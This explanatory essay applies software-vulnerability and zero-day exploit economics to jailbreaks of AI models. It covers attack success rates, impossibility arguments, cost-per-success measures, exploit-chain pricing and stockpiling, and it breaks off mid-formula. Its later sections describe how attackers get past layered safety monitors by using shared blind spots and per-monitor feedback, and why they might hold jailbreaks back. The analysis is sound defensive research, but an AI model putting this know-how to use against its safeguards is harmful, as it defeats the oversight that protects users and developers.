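# Software vulnerability economics as a model for AI jailbreaks that cannot be fully prevented

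## Why a jailbreak may always exist, and what counting cost would mean

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards and obtain help its developer meant it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous collections of text that include dangerous knowledge, and developers try to stop users from using that knowledge to write malware or make a biological weapon, for example.

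Software engineers have never managed to write large programs free of exploitable bugs, but breaking into well-defended software has become very expensive, which keeps many attackers out. If jailbreaks are as permanent as bugs, it may be more useful to judge a model's safeguards by what a working jailbreak costs an attacker than by how many attacks succeed. Whether jailbreaks are permanent depends first on what "permanent" means, because people use the word for two quite different claims.

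### Safeguards and attack success rates

Developers combine several safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which explains how the company protects one of its strongest models, describes a typical arrangement. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems running alongside the model, block exchanges that look harmful. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that a prompt that gets slightly past them still produces nothing dangerous. Most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

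Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests attacked, that succeed within a stated budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally count requests rather than attempts, so a request for help with a fraudulent website counts as a success if any attempt on it works. They re-examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The first method was scored on 392 answers per request and the second on one. If each independent try has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same safeguard can therefore have an ASR of 1% or 98%, depending on how many times the tester tries each request.

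### Existence and a positive rate

The claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable can mean either of two things. The existence claim is that for every set of safeguards S, at least one prompt defeats S. The positive-rate claim is that attack success has a nonzero floor, meaning that there is a number ε greater than zero such that, for every S, an attacker with a given budget succeeds at a rate of at least ε.

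Passwords show how different the existence of an attack is from the difficulty of finding it. In their 1975 survey of computer protection, Saltzer and Schroeder counted 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. One of them opens the account, so a successful attack always exists, and a computer that tries a million passwords a second finds it in under half a second. A correct twelve-letter password also exists, but the same computer would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Each added letter divides the chance of a lucky guess by 26. The chance approaches zero without reaching it, so no fixed ε above zero is a floor for passwords of every length. With unlimited guesses, the attacker always gets in. A floor on the attacker's chance of success is therefore meaningful only when the number of guesses is fixed.

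### Vassilev's argument

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026, IEEE Security & Privacy), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues mathematically that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The full proof, in the preprint (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of the theorem, which deals with the length of computer programs.

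Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting an irrelevant sentence in front. For any number n, only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts cannot be printed by any program that short. Suppose the checker could verify this about one of them. A search program could then go through all prompts and all proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt. The search program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. But then it prints a prompt that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. So for large n the checker can never verify that a forbidden prompt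 has this property, although infinitely many do.

Vassilev infers from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which is more than the proof shows. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about how long a program must be to print a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without settling that question. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks. Moreover, a guardrail that refuses every request is finite and no prompt can evade it, so the result can hold only for guardrails that let ordinary users through.

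Vassilev's informal reasoning is more persuasive. Guardrails work from a limited set of rules, while human language offers practically endless ways to disguise a request. Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and Vassilev extends the theorem to that case. A complete list of bad prompts then exists in principle, but no defender has the resources to compile it. Lower-case letters and spaces alone make about 10¹⁴³ different 100-character prompts, and Vassilev notes that the whole Earth lacks the resources to test every string a real model accepts.

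### Existing is not the same as being easy to find

Even if the theorem held in its strongest form, it would not establish how hard a jailbreak is to find. Vassilev stresses that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct one, and recommends that defenders search for new adversarial prompts and update their rules before anyone else finds those prompts.

Other theorists have shown that an attack can exist yet be practically impossible to find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers in general, meaning programs that sort inputs into categories, and attackers who try to fool them by changing an input slightly. They took a vulnerable classifier and attached to each input a digital signature, a short code that is infeasible to forge without the secret key. Their modified classifier rejects any input whose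 signature does not match. An attacker with unlimited computing power can alter the input and try every possible signature until one fits, but an attacker with realistic computing power cannot, unless standard cryptography fails. In one of their constructions, the error rate is almost zero against realistic attackers and about one half against unlimited ones.

This device cannot protect chatbot prompts, because they arrive from strangers as free text. For some language models, an attacker can even write harmful prompts easily that no efficient filter can tell from innocent ones, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They used a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes moments to seal and a long computation to open. The model has time to open it, but the filter does not, because a useful filter must run much faster than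 the model. The proof requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, so it cannot simply refuse everything. The researchers concede that their model behaves in a contrived way, and their theorem covers only filters that cannot see the model's internal workings. Some models can therefore have jailbreaks that are easy to write, but there may also be systems that only an attacker with enormous resources could break. Finding out where a deployed model falls between these extremes requires measurement.

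*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves a lower bound on the probability that an attacker finds a jailbreak. The proof assumes that the attacker can find prompts that move the model's output up to a set distance towards harmful answers. The chance of success grows with that distance. A defender can weaken the guarantee by limiting how far attackers can move the output, so the theorem does not give a single minimum probability that holds for every defence.

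Experiments have trouble establishing a floor as well, partly because the program or person who judges the answers makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as successes. Set α to zero and the measured ASR equals FPR. A judge that misreads 2% of harmless answers would produce a steady 2% "floor" against a model that nobody had jailbroken at all.

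Developers have reached their view from experience. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible" for any provider, though it reported that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak of its Fable model. Later that month it went further, writing that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Anthropic made both statements while defending Fable after a reported jailbreak, when it had reason to present some jailbreaks as normal. Still, a developer gains little commercially by admitting that its safeguards will fail, and the admission fits the existence claim. Neither statement commits Anthropic to a floor, and the company expects serious jailbreaks to be costly and rare.

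### The comparison with software

A footnote to the admission says that no piece of software is immune to vulnerabilities either. Computer scientists have long lived with this. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and they borrowed the work factor principle from physical security. Under this principle, the designer compares the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. For example, a safe does not have to be unbreakable if the burglar lacks the tools and time to open it.

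Microsoft's figures show how this can work while bugs persist. *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* covers severe flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Attackers exploited 70 such flaws in Microsoft products in 2010 and 20 in 2013. The company credits protections built into its products, which made it harder and more expensive to write a reliable exploit, meaning working code that turns a bug into unauthorised access. Customers had also begun to install updates faster, so the protections don't account for the whole decline. The best-equipped attackers carried on, and the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before any fix existed, fell much less, from 18 in 2011 to 13 in 2013.

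Vassilev wants the same for AI. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the result, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, Vassilev describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Reaching it involves constant searching by red-teamers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, along with continual updates and preparation for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. In the same footnote, Anthropic concedes that the comparison is weak in one respect, since engineers generally find and patch software flaws more easily than jailbreaks.

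### Discovery cost, cost per use and breaking even

"The cost of an attack" covers two kinds of cost. The discovery cost is what an attacker spends once, in money, computing or expert time, to find a jailbreak or exploit. The cost per use is what it takes to use it each time after that. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) warned that the cost of designing an attack may be very different from the cost of launching it.

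Write D for the discovery cost, u for the cost per use, N for the number of uses and v for what each use is worth to the attacker on average. The attack breaks even when

N × v = D + N × u, or equivalently v = u + D/N.

Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,000 to find and $1 to use. An attacker who uses it once must gain more than $1,001 to profit, but one who uses it a thousand times needs to gain only more than $2 per use. A high discovery cost therefore protects well against a single use but poorly against mass use, and prompts are easy to copy. The break-even condition compares an attack's cost with the attacker's gain, whereas the work factor compares it with the attacker's resources. An attacker who can't afford the discovery cost is kept out no matter how much they would gain, while a well-funded attacker is deterred only if the gain is too small. The value of a successful attack also varies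 greatly between attackers, such as a fraudster and a would-be mass murderer.

### Expected cost of a success

When an attacker simply keeps trying, the expected cost follows from the success rate. Let each attempt cost c and succeed with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker pays c for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start. The expected cost E thus satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

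E = c/p.

The ratio c/p is a discovery cost if the attempts find a prompt that works reliably from then on, but a cost per use if each new success takes a new round of attempts.

The security company Irregular has argued that testers should report the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines "Expected Cost per Success" as the cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. A model that completes a task in 1% of runs looks incapable, but at $1 a run a success costs $100 on average, which many criminals can afford. Irregular studied AI models that carry out hacking tasks, and found a case where the task with the higher success rate was over four times as expensive to complete. The model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. It completed a longer attack, which required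 moving between machines inside a network, in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

The arithmetic carries over to jailbreaks, with invented numbers for two models:

| | Success rate per attempt | Cost per attempt | Expected cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | $0.10 | $10 |
| Model B | 5% | $50 | $1,000 |

Model B's attack success rate (ASR) is five times model A's, but an attacker who has to pay for attempts would choose model A, where each success costs a hundredth as much.

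The figure is an average, and individual attackers can do much better or worse. If each try costs $1 and has a 1% chance of success, someone with exactly $100 fails about 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of success takes $299. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and have a constant price, which is often not true of real attacks. Irregular warns against relying on it where one failed attempt alerts the defender or closes off the attack.

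If no attempt succeeds, c/p cannot be calculated from the test results. Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before giving up, because that amount can be used to estimate a minimum for the expected cost of a success. If n independent attempts all fail, p is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so the expected cost of a success is above roughly a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore supports a lower bound of about $3,300, while spending $2 supports one of about 67 cents.

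Such bounds hold only for the method the tester repeated, and someone else may know a better one. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that a designer can calculate how long it takes to try every password, but that reliable estimates are "very difficult to make" when an attacker has to search for an undiscovered mistake. A red-teamer who finds a jailbreak for $1,000 has shown that it costs no more than that for a person of the same skill, but not how much less the next person might pay.

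## Phone exploits: bugs remain while prices rise

In January 2019, Zerodium raised its top offer for a way to break into an iPhone from $1.5 million to $2 million. Zerodium was an exploit broker, which buys zero-days from the people who find them and resells them, mainly for government use. The $2 million was for a "zero-click" attack, which takes over a phone without its owner doing anything. The offer for a "one-click" attack, which requires the owner to open a link, rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. Schneier (2019), in *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, attributed the increases to growing demand and to reliable attacks becoming harder to build. Growing demand does not make a phone safer, so a price can measure security only if we can separate the two causes.

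### What buyers offer

Prices were already rising before 2019. In 2015, Zerodium offered a $1 million prize for an attack on iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and warned that "secure does not mean unbreakable" (Fortune, 2015). A year later, it tripled its standing offer from $500,000 to $1.5 million (Fortune, 2016).

Newer brokers offered more. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million in 2019 and, in 2024, up to $9 million for zero-click attacks that arrive by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. SC Magazine reported that Crowdfense's 2024 list put other iPhone attacks at $5 million to $7 million and Android attacks at up to $5 million. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found similar figures in public price lists in early 2026.

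The highest public offer is $20 million, from the Russian broker Operation Zero in September 2023. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces the broker's announcement, which gives $200,000 to $20 million as the range for everything from a single exploit to a complete attack. SecurityWeek instead described the $20 million as an increase from $200,000. A new firm, Advanced Security Solutions, also offered $20 million in August 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025). The two may not be independent bidders. MeriTalk reported that when the US Treasury sanctioned both in February 2026, it described the new firm's owner as an associate of Operation Zero.

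Apple also pays for attacks so it can fix the flaws behind them. In October 2025 it announced that it would double its top bug bounty from $1 million to $2 million. Bonuses of up to 150% can raise the total to $5 million. The full bonus requires a flaw in unreleased test software that also defeats Lockdown Mode, a hardened setting for people at high risk of attack.

Buyers differ in what they pay for, so these offers can't be read as a single price series. But Zerodium, Crowdfense and Apple each at least doubled their top offers over the years.

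iPhones still have exploitable bugs. In September 2026 Apple patched a zero-day linked to an "extremely sophisticated attack" (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*). It was the second of its kind that year, according to *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In November a research team called Calif posted a video of what it said was an exploit running on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, but five days later it had published no technical details, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026). The number of reported bugs is growing because AI tools now find many of them. In *Security Bite*, Waichulis (2026) was struck by how many of the bugs fixed in Apple's July 2026 updates were credited to such tools.

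### Why one bug is no longer enough

Mark Dowd founded Azimuth Security, a company that developed exploits for Western intelligence agencies. In the podcast interview *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2024), he recalls that a complete attack on a phone once took two bugs. One let the attacker run code on the phone remotely, for example when its owner opened a web page. The other gave the attacker control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything else.

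Phone makers then put barriers between these steps. The browser now runs in a sandbox, which confines it to a few files and functions. An attacker who takes over the browser can do little without another exploit to escape the sandbox.

Other barriers make the bugs harder to use. Many exploits overwrite part of a phone's memory so that a program follows the attacker's instructions. On newer iPhones, the processor attaches a cryptographic code to the addresses that tell a program where to go next. If an attacker replaces an address but can't produce the matching code, the program crashes.

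Apple added a separate layer that stops the kernel from changing the most sensitive parts of memory, and later replaced it with a stronger one. An attacker who has captured the kernel therefore needs another exploit to gain full control. The iPhone 17 added Memory Integrity Enforcement, which uses hardware to check that programs access only the memory they are allowed to use. Dowd says that sellers who once had to maintain three parts of an attack now have to maintain about five, and that buyers get less access to the phone despite the extra work.

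The maximum rewards that Apple lists for an attack through the Safari browser show how much each barrier matters:

| How far the attack gets | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Runs code inside the browser's sandbox | $10,000 |
| Escapes from the sandbox | $300,000 |
| Gains control of the kernel | $1,000,000 |

Finding a bug in the browser, which used to be half of the attack, now earns 1% of the full reward.

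The change has affected hobbyists too. The word "jailbreak" comes from iPhone owners who break into their own phones to install software Apple does not allow. According to iDownloadBlog's *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren't released as frequently as they once were*, hobbyists had a kernel exploit for iOS 16 but could not build a jailbreak because they had no way around the layer protecting the kernel's memory. They had to wait until the security company Kaspersky exposed Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign whose attackers had found a way past that layer.

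### Costs add and reliabilities multiply

Security engineers call a series of exploits like this an exploit chain. Suppose a chain has n links, and that link i costs cᵢ to develop and works with probability rᵢ, independently of the others. The whole chain then has

cost C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ and reliability R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

A chain of four links that each work 90% of the time works only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For the chain to work 95% of the time, each link has to work 98.7% of the time. The total cost therefore grows faster than the number of links, because each link has to be more reliable than it would alone. According to Dowd, raising an exploit's reliability from about 70% to above 95% on a wide range of phones is often most of the work. Spies care about reliability because a failed attempt may crash the phone and alert its owner. Joining the links also adds to the cost, because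 exploits are fragile and two that work separately may not work together.

A chain also stops working when the phone maker fixes any one of its links, but the attacker only has to replace that link. If four links cost $500,000 each, one fix disables a $2 million chain that the attacker can repair for $500,000. Defenders do the most damage when they block a technique that many exploits share. Dowd describes how exploit developers settle on the best way to do something and build it into all their exploits, so a single change to the target can disable twenty at once.

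### Layers of AI safeguards

Developers of AI models also use several layers of defence, which can make a successful attack much more expensive. Suppose three monitors check each exchange with a model, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. At $1 an attempt, the expected cost of a success, c/p, rises from $10 with one monitor to $1,000 with three.

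Independence is a strong assumption, though. If all three monitors miss exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 10%. Even a small overlap matters. Suppose each monitor still misses 10% of attacks, but 1% of attacks get past all three because of a shared blind spot, and the remaining misses are independent. Together the monitors then miss about 1.1% of attacks, eleven times as many as with full independence, and the attacker's expected cost per success falls from $1,000 to about $93.

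Several monitors may well miss the same attacks because they may all read the same text, whereas each exploit in a phone chain gets past a different kind of barrier. If developers train the monitors on similar examples, a disguise that fools one is more likely to fool the others. An attacker who finds a shared weakness can also keep using it, so the 1.1% average over a varied set of test attacks is a poor guide to whether the next attempt will succeed.

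The number of attempts an attack takes also depends on what attackers can learn from failure. If they can tell which monitor stopped them and can reuse what beat the earlier ones, they need about ten attempts for each monitor, or 30 in all. If they see only a refusal and have to beat all three monitors at once, they need about 1,000. Phone attackers can usually work on one link in an exploit chain at a time, on a phone of their own. AI developers who run models on their own servers can make it harder to attack one monitor at a time by giving the same response whichever monitor blocked the request.

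Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests. Three monitors that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block about 3% if their errors were independent.

### The idea of a price for security

Researchers proposed measuring security by price well before Zerodium published one. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that poor security is often a problem of incentives. Customers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay more for it, and makers have little reason to spend money on security. Used-car markets have the same problem when buyers cannot recognise a bad car.

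A numerical measure of security would help customers compare products. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in a system. Schechter wanted to estimate it with a market in which a software maker offers a reward for a new vulnerability and raises the reward until somebody claims it. As long as nobody does, the cost of finding a vulnerability is probably higher than the reward. Once somebody does, the reward is an estimate of the most that person could have spent finding it. In 2006 Anderson and Tyler Moore noted in *The Economics of Information Security* that two firms were already buying vulnerabilities openly, but neither published its prices.

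Apple raised its bounty to $100,000 for a way to get completely past Gatekeeper, the part of the Mac's operating system that checks downloaded programs, without any action by the user. At the time, nobody had ever reported one, although the bounty had covered Gatekeeper since 2020. This is evidence that such an attack is expensive, but only if the people able to find one would choose to report it to Apple. Someone who could sell it for more, or who wanted to use it, would also leave the reward unclaimed.

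Dullien (2017), a researcher on Google's team of bug hunters, raises a different objection in the talk *Repeated vs. single-round games in security*, arguing that defenders should ask how much work the next exploit takes, since professional attackers need many of them. Learning how a modern browser works takes one to four months, but after that bugs are not scarce, and a technique for defeating a protection often works again with similar bugs. Suppose, for illustration, that learning takes four months and each exploit takes one more. The first exploit then takes five months, but ten take 14 months, or 1.4 months each. Anyone who timed only the first would overestimate the average more than threefold. Jailbreak estimates could be wrong in the same way if a red-teamer who needs weeks to find one jailbreak can find another in a day.

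Dullien also doubted that protections alone could make software secure if developers kept introducing new bugs. High starting costs drive away hobbyists who would have reported bugs and got them fixed, which leaves more bugs for professionals to find. In Dowd's later account, which is more favourable to defenders, professionals too were paying more for each exploit chain by 2024 and getting less from it.

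### Advertised prices and actual sales

Published offers are a poor guide to what exploits sell for. Zerodium offered "up to" $2.5 million for a full Android attack, but Dowd says that price was for a best case that almost nothing on the market matches. Buyers want to know which makes of phone the attack works on, whether it needs special radio equipment near the target, and whether the phone's owner will notice anything. An attack that falls short on one of these may be worthless to a particular buyer.

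Stagefright, a group of Android flaws that became famous in 2015, shows that widespread flaws can still be hard to exploit. The flaws affected most Android phones, and people assumed an exploit for them was worth a fortune. But leading public researchers never turned them into a reliable, unnoticed attack by text message. Dowd recalls one attempt that needed about 2,000 messages and worked only on some phones. The seller would have needed another exploit to gain full control.

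Few exploit sales become public, but a US criminal case revealed some. Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, which grew partly out of Azimuth, stole exploits from the company and sold them to Operation Zero. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reports that the first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000. Williams sold eight exploit components in all for up to $4 million, The Hacker News (2026) reported, or at most $500,000 each on average. This is far below the broker's headline offer of $20 million, but the prices aren't directly comparable. Williams sold components, not necessarily complete chains, and the first sale came before the $20 million offer. A thief also has no development costs to recover. His employer put its losses at $35 million.

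Apple's average payment is also well below its maximum. From 2020 to October 2025, it paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, or about $44,000 each, though it paid $500,000 for several reports.

How long an exploit lasts affects its price. Software updates keep breaking exploits, so buyers expect the seller to repair them for an agreed period, often as part of the price. Some sellers offer subscriptions, and others receive payment in instalments that may stop if the exploit stops working. Williams was paid separately for "follow-on support", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*.

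Sellers can also sell the same exploit several times, sometimes to different agencies of one government. A developer who spends $3 million on an exploit can break even by selling it to three agencies for $1 million each. The price is then the right measure of what each agency pays to attack, but it is only a third of what the exploit cost to find. Dowd expects intelligence agencies to demand exclusive sales more often, because one careless buyer can expose an exploit that others have paid for. Exclusive sales would push prices up even if exploits became no harder to find.

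### Scarcity and demand

Exploit prices rise both when phones become harder to break and when more governments want exploits. The number of exploits sold would help distinguish the two causes. Fewer reach the market when phones are harder to break, whereas higher demand leads more people to look for exploits, so the number should grow. Nobody publishes sales figures, but Zerodium briefly revealed whether supply was rising or falling.

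In September 2019, eight months after raising its prices, Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone attack from $1.5 million to $1 million. In Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*, its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said that iOS exploits had "flooded" the market because many researchers had turned to the iPhone full time. High prices may have helped attract them. A director of Crowdfense agreed that supply had grown but said many of the new exploit chains weren't good enough for intelligence work.

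In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying three kinds of iPhone exploit, including sandbox escapes. It had offered up to $500,000 for an attack on Safari with a sandbox escape, then cut the price to $200,000 for the two months before it stopped buying, according to CyberScoop's *Zero-day broker*. SecurityWeek reported that the pause was meant to last two or three months. Bekrar took the surplus of exploits as a sign that iPhone security was getting worse. Other researchers attributed it to Apple's recent invitation to the public to probe its systems, and to some bug finders' unhappiness with how the company treated people who reported bugs.

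The surplus was limited to particular links in the exploit chain. Bekrar said that iPhone security still depended on two obstacles, the cryptographic codes on memory addresses and the difficulty of keeping control of a phone after it restarts. When every link is necessary, one scarce link can keep the whole chain expensive even if a plentiful link loses its market value. An average price for all iPhone exploits would hide this.

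Demand also matters. Operation Zero gave "high demand on the market" as the reason for its $20 million offer. Its chief executive said prices might be temporary and depended heavily on what was available, Cyber Security News reported. When Android attacks became more expensive than iPhone attacks in 2019, Bekrar credited improvements in Android's security. The Crowdfense director said that important people were switching to Android, and that Android phones differ so much that one attack rarely works on all of them. Dullien had predicted in 2017 that prices would rise as people moved more of their lives onto computers.

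The best evidence that phones became harder to break is therefore the growing number of links in an exploit chain, which does not depend on what anyone is willing to pay. A researcher who has written iPhone exploits for years offers some further support, recalling that people often used to publish working attacks on the newest version of iOS but that this has not happened since 2020. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rising prices also give people a reason to sell their exploits privately, and Apple has hired several of the hobbyists who used to publish them.

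The cost has changed who can attack an up-to-date phone. Apple says the only attacks it sees on the iPhone's whole system come from makers of commercial spyware, whose exploit chains cost millions of dollars to develop and target very few people. Dowd says smaller agencies are being priced out. Some share tools with better-funded partners, and others make do with exploits for flaws the manufacturer has already fixed, which work only on phones that haven't been updated. In November 2026 the security firm Sekoia described a campaign that attacked iPhones and Android phones through websites their owners were likely to visit. It used only flaws that had already been fixed, so phones with the latest software were safe.

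## Zero-day stockpiles and jailbreaks held back

A government that spends $2 million on an exploit is paying to use it until somebody fixes the underlying flaw, which may take a few weeks or more than ten years. Exploits that last are worth storing, so governments and their suppliers keep stockpiles of unused zero-days. Attackers could do the same with jailbreaks. If they do, developers are not seeing the best jailbreaks attackers have, and safeguards look stronger than they are.

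### How long exploits stay secret

Exploit developers rarely share their records, but one private group gave the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, access to its own. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, call the group BUSBY and analyse 207 of its exploits from 2002 to 2016. About 38% relied on vulnerabilities that were still secret and 40% on vulnerabilities that had become public. The rest were harder to classify. In 21 cases, programmers had removed the flaw while rewriting the code, without anyone reporting it as a security problem, so the exploit worked only on older versions of the software.

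To estimate lifetimes, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and a vulnerability that was clearly either secret or public. Averaging only the exploits that had become public would have left out the longest-lasting ones, which were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart therefore used methods that medical researchers use when patients outlive a study. They found that half of the exploits lasted more than 5.07 years (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 7.55 years). A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted at least 9.53 years.

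Ablon and Bogart estimated that exploits stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Some were still secret, and nobody knows when those will be exposed, so the estimate assumes that an exploit's risk of exposure does not change with its age.

All of these figures come from one group of skilled developers, BUSBY, which withheld an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. In a 2017 conference talk on the data, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections. They also measure how long a vulnerability stayed out of public view, not how long its exploit was useful. The lifetime analysis leaves out the 21 exploits that rewritten code had disabled, yet developers told RAND that code changes ended most of their exploits. An exploit's useful life against targets that keep their software updated is therefore probably shorter than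 6.9 years. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the vulnerability research company Exodus, put the average closer to one year.

### How often somebody else finds the same bug

A stockpile also loses value when outsiders find the same vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart define the collision rate as the share of a stockpile's vulnerabilities that outsiders find and disclose in a given period. Over the whole 14 years it was about 40%. When they calculated it year by year, removing exposed exploits from the stockpile at the end of each year, the median was 5.76%. For 90-day periods the median was 0.87%.

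The median yearly rate looks too low given the average lifetime. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk is constant, about 13% of them should become public each year. Part of the gap exists because the yearly rate includes exploits that the lifetime analysis left out, such as those of uncertain status. The median also doesn't show how bad the worst years were, and the yearly rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Someone budgeting for replacements needs the average loss, including the bad years. Over 30-day periods the median collision rate was zero, even though outsiders eventually exposed two-fifths of the exploits. In a later talk, Ablon cautioned that it is easy to manipulate the meaning of a collision rate by choosing a different interval.

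*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a panel presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017), included higher estimated rates from other data: 10.1% overall, 17.1% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for Android. More people probably search such popular products for bugs.

RAND could compare BUSBY's private collection only with public knowledge, so it could not tell how often two governments secretly hold the same vulnerability. That overlap matters a great deal when a government decides whether to keep a vulnerability secret. The US government has a formal process for that decision. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, if rediscovery is rare enough and vulnerabilities last long enough, officials following the process in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the stockpile.

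### Paying for time

Once BUSBY had found a vulnerability, it usually wrote an exploit quickly. The median time was 22 days, and 71% of exploits were ready within a month, although the slowest took 955 days. These figures exclude the time spent looking for each vulnerability, which the group's records don't include. Developers told RAND that the search generally takes longer than writing the exploit.

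Exploit prices also have to cover work that never sells. Developers often guess what customers will want, because customers may be unable to reveal their targets. One team told RAND that about half of its exploits went unsold, while another sold 99%. If half go unsold and all cost the same to make, each sale has to cover the cost of two exploits. The business was less lucrative than headline prices suggest. A company with seven or eight top researchers might earn $1 million to $2.5 million a year from exploits, and most of that went on their pay. By 2025, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, described zero-day work as increasingly difficult and expensive, with "feast-or-famine" contracts.

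The price of an exploit means little without its expected life. A $2 million exploit costs about $24,000 a month if it lasts 6.9 years and $167,000 a month if it lasts one year. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated that keeping at least five working cyber weapons for five years would cost the Marine Corps $125 million to $375 million, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each of the five. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the vulnerabilities will last. The paper found that phone makers release minor updates every 20 days on average, compared with 178 days for makers of industrial control systems.

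Using an exploit can shorten its life, because the target may notice the attack and capture the code. Suppose a stored exploit lasts L months on average, its owner uses it k times a month, and each use has a probability q of exposing it. The monthly risk of losing it is then roughly 1/L from other causes plus kq from use, so the owner can expect

N = k / (1/L + kq)

uses in all. Take L as 83 months, or 6.9 years, and q as 1%. An owner who uses the exploit once a month gets about 45 uses, which works out at $44,000 each for a $2 million exploit. At ten uses a month, the owner gets 89 uses at $22,000 each, but the exploit lasts only nine months. However fast the owner works, N stays below 1/q, or 100. This is the N in the break-even condition v = u + D/N, so a high risk of exposure stops an attacker from spreading the discovery cost over many uses.

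None of the exploit developers RAND interviewed thought that customers had exposed their exploits by using them, though developers rarely learn what customers do. The risk of exposure is probably higher for jailbreaks. A phone exploit runs on the victim's phone, where the manufacturer can't see it, but someone who jailbreaks a model on an AI company's servers sends that company every prompt. The company can also change its safety classifiers for all users at once, whereas a phone maker has to wait for customers to install an update.

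### When waiting pays

An attacker with a new jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable model. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of this choice. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so after each h months the chance that it still works is half what it was. It may fail because the developer improves its classifiers, because somebody else reports it, or because it does not work on newer models. Meanwhile, the capability of AI models doubles every t months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. If using it now is worth 1, the expected value of waiting d months is

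V(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t).

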